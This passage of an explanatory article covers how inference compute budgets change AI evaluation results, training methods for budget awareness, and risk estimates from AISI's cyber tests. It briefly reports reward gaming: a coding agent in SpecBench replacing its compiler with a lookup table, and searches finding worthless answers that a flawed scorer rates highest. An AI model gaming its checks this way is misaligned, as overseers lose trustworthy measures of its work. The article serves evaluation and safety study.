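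The average can also rise while the system gets much worse at one kind of task. Suppose 20 of the 200 tasks involve databases, and A solves 14 of these at 1 million tokens but only 4 at 16 million. If it improves from 102 to 116 on the other 180 tasks, its average still rises from 58% to 60%. AISI reports a similar pattern between generations of real models, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set, even though they do better on average.

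Some failures are too rare for a test of this size to catch reliably. If none of 200 runs deletes a customer's files, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a week would delete files about 15 times a week. The company should read the logs of the worst runs and run extra tests on the kinds of task where a mistake would do serious damage.

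Finally, the company should record the budget at which B overtakes A, here about 4 million tokens. It can use A below that budget and B above it. If it can't re-tune the agent, it can cap A at 4 million tokens, where A's hidden score is highest.

### What evaluators find at larger budgets

Most published tests of AI agents use only one budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, measured the effect of larger budgets. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 up to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working text grew too long, the program replaced the older parts with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

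The table shows the average gain over typical published budgets, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
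| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The gains on software tasks are small partly because the typical budgets are already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

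These curves can't show a decline, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. A model that found the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one still got full credit. In the runs without feedback, they also scored only the first or only the last answer, which lowered solve rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct answer kept it. An operator whose system delivers its last answer should therefore score that answer in testing.

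McFadyen and colleagues also found that rankings can change with the budget. They compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any succeeded. Ten attempts became better at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. Even at the full budget, three of the newer models did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt. A real system would gain less from ten attempts, because it would also have to recognise a correct one.

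The budget can also change conclusions about risk. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human if the model is to complete it 80% of the time. For the leading models in its cybersecurity tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The estimated trend in horizons over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Around 8% of the tasks in one set needed at least 10 million tokens. A model that seems harmless because it can't finish an attack may therefore become dangerous with more compute, even if none of its approximations fail.

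AISI had kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens because with more tokens, the models would have succeeded too often on its short tasks for it to estimate a time horizon. The limit also made models easier to compare, but a company deciding what to allow in practice needs results at the budgets it will use. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

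### Budgets that nobody has tried

A curve that rises smoothly up to 16 million tokens is weak evidence about what happens at 160 million. Suppose again that one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest score. With 100 candidates, such an answer appears in only 1% of searches, so a small test will probably miss it. With 1,600 candidates, it appears in 15%.

A flat curve is also hard to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues found that two models had stopped improving by 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had completed most of the steps. In other tests, a curve may flatten because the program running the agent limits the number of turns or handles long histories badly. Fixing either problem could make performance rise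 again.

Results at small budgets sometimes predict results at larger ones. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N held for far more candidates than were used to choose it. But it described a gradual decline, and a similar formula could not have predicted when the coding agent in *SpecBench* would replace its compiler with a lookup table. AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs, and lists their reliability as an open question. Until such forecasts are reliable, an operator can set a hard limit at the largest budget tested and repeat the test at a higher budget before raising the limit.

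### Telling a model how much budget is left

Tests can reveal when a system is poorly suited to its compute budget, and developers can reduce that risk by designing it for a range of budgets. Researchers did this for looped networks by training them with random loop counts. If the scorer is the weak point, soft selection and strong checks on selected outputs may help more.

A language model can also receive its budget as part of its input. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, inserted eight special tokens into a model's reasoning, spaced evenly over the budget, to mark how much remained. Because the markers represent fractions, the same eight work for 2,000 tokens or 10,000. The researchers first had the model imitate solutions with these markers and then used reinforcement learning. Most of the reward was for correct answers, and a smaller part depended on length:

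length reward = max(1 − γ × ((*B* − *L*)/*B*)², 0).

Here *B* is the budget, *L* is the length of the answer, and γ is 1 for answers within the budget and 16 for longer ones. An answer that uses half its budget gets a length reward of 0.75, and one that exceeds its budget by a quarter gets 0.

Training began with a budget of 6,000 tokens, moved down to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and ended with a random mixture of all four. Varying the budget gave the model an incentive to use the stated budget, which was missing when Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a model with a single fixed budget.

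On two sets of mathematics problems, Wen and colleagues improved accuracy by an average of 4.2% over the original models across different budgets. The smaller model finished 47% of its answers within a 2,000-token budget after the first stage of training and 80% after the full training. The stage with a 2,000-token budget lowered accuracy at 10,000 tokens from 87.2% to 85.2%, and the stage with mixed budgets raised it to 87.4%. This could mean that short budgets teach habits that mixed budgets undo, but the model answered only 500 questions once each, so changes of 2 points could be chance.

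On harder AIME problems, the method made little difference. With 10,000 tokens, the trained model scored 28.9%, the same as the original. Wen and colleagues didn't test larger budgets, so their results don't show whether a model can make good use of a budget far larger than those it was trained with.

### Training for the selection method

If a system will draw 64 answers and choose among them, the model doesn't need to be right every time. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, adjusted training to take this into account. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability *p*, at least one of *N* independent answers is correct with probability

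1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Their method multiplies each training example's usual influence on the model by

*Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N*−1) / (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*).

This weight measures how much a small improvement on that problem would raise the chance of at least one correct answer. For *N* = 64, it is about 0.72 if the model solves the problem 1% of the time and practically zero if it solves the problem half the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and stops pushing the model towards certainty on easy ones.

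The table shows how often Mistral-7B, an older open model, gave at least one correct answer after being trained on competition mathematics with different values of *N*.

| Training | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | **15.8%** | 29.6% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| For 4 answers | 15.2% | **30.5%** | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| For 16 answers | 14.5% | 30.1% | **50.9%** | 66.2% |
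| For 64 answers | 13.5% | 28.5% | 49.4% | **67.6%** |

Each model did best at the budget it was tuned for, as in the invented comparison of agents A and B. Most of the differences between neighbouring models are within the margin of error, but the standard model's 8-point deficit at 64 answers is harder to attribute to chance.

The pattern was less clear when the system chose the most common answer. With 64 votes, the model trained for 64 scored 24.9%, the model trained for 16 scored 26.2%, and the standard model scored 23.9%, all within the margin of error of one another. Ousherovitch and Tewari suggest that training for a larger *N* can make the updates noisier, and that they may have set the number of votes needed to win more accurately for the 16-vote model.

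Compute Aligned Training lets a developer match the tuning budget to the budget the system will have, but the developer still has to predict that budget. The results in the table also assume that the system can recognise a correct answer. If the scorer is flawed, a model that produces more varied answers may give the search more wrong answers that the scorer rates too highly.

### Training models to reason beyond their training budget

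Other methods aim to keep a model improving past its rollout cap. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a model benefits from more attempts if it can check answers better than it can produce them. Suppose each attempt fails 90% of the time and the model always recognises a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 is correct is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). A model that can't check its answers gains little from trying again.

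In a number game where models could easily check a proposed equation, models trained with about 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times that budget. On multiplication, where the model rarely checked its work, 16 times the budget added at most 2 points. After the model learned to check its multiplication, it also improved with longer reasoning on that task.

Reinforcement learning can encourage this checking by penalising wrong answers. If a model stops early with a wrong answer, the penalty makes it less likely to stop there and more likely to try something else. In the experiments on budget internalization, penalties had the opposite effect. The outcome seems to depend on whether most failures are short wrong answers or long unfinished ones.

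The e3 recipe raises the token cap and problem difficulty together. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained first on easy problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with a cap of 16,000. To choose a cap, Setlur and colleagues look for the smallest budget at which doubling the tokens would improve performance by no more than 20%. A version trained with a 4,000-token cap did best at 4,000 tokens but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000. Starting with a 16,000-token cap made training harder, and the resulting model did worse at 16,000 tokens than one trained with a cap of 8,000.

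With the full recipe, accuracy on AIME rose from 35.5% to 43.8%, and the model continued to improve up to 32,000 tokens, twice its final cap. This twofold margin is useful, but it doesn't cover the sixteenfold increase in the invented example.

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) went further by changing how the model uses a long budget. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a short summary, discards the reasoning and starts another round with only the problem and the summary. The operator can add as many rounds as they like without making any single stretch of reasoning longer than the model was trained to handle.

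They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to continue from such summaries. Each training session covered only a few rounds, but the program saved the summaries and reused them as starting points, so the model could train on later rounds without regenerating all the earlier ones. The table compares the trained model with other models on the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions.

| Model | Tokens allowed | HMMT | AIME |
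|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one stretch of reasoning | 16,000 | 39.8% | 46.0% |
| Base model with summaries | 192,000 | 56.7% | 59.4% |
| Trained model with summaries | 192,000 | 66.3% | 74.9% |
| Specialised reasoning model, one stretch | 81,000 | 62.5% | 81.3% |

The trained model reached nearly 70% on HMMT with 512,000 tokens, 32 times the length of a single training rollout. It also improved on science questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. On AIME, it still scored lower than a reasoning model of the same size that used fewer tokens.

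The method works less well if the model is poor at following instructions, because it leaves important details out of its summaries or ignores the summaries. Each round must also be long enough for the model to make progress. Cutting rounds from 16,000 tokens to 8,000 made little difference, but at 4,000 nearly half the reasoning was unfinished and accuracy fell substantially.

Wu and colleagues train each round separately, assuming that successive rounds generally bring the model closer to a solution. The system returns the answer from its last round, not the best one it has found, so a later round can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Accuracy still rose overall in their tests, but an operator who wants to run more rounds would have to check that it keeps rising.
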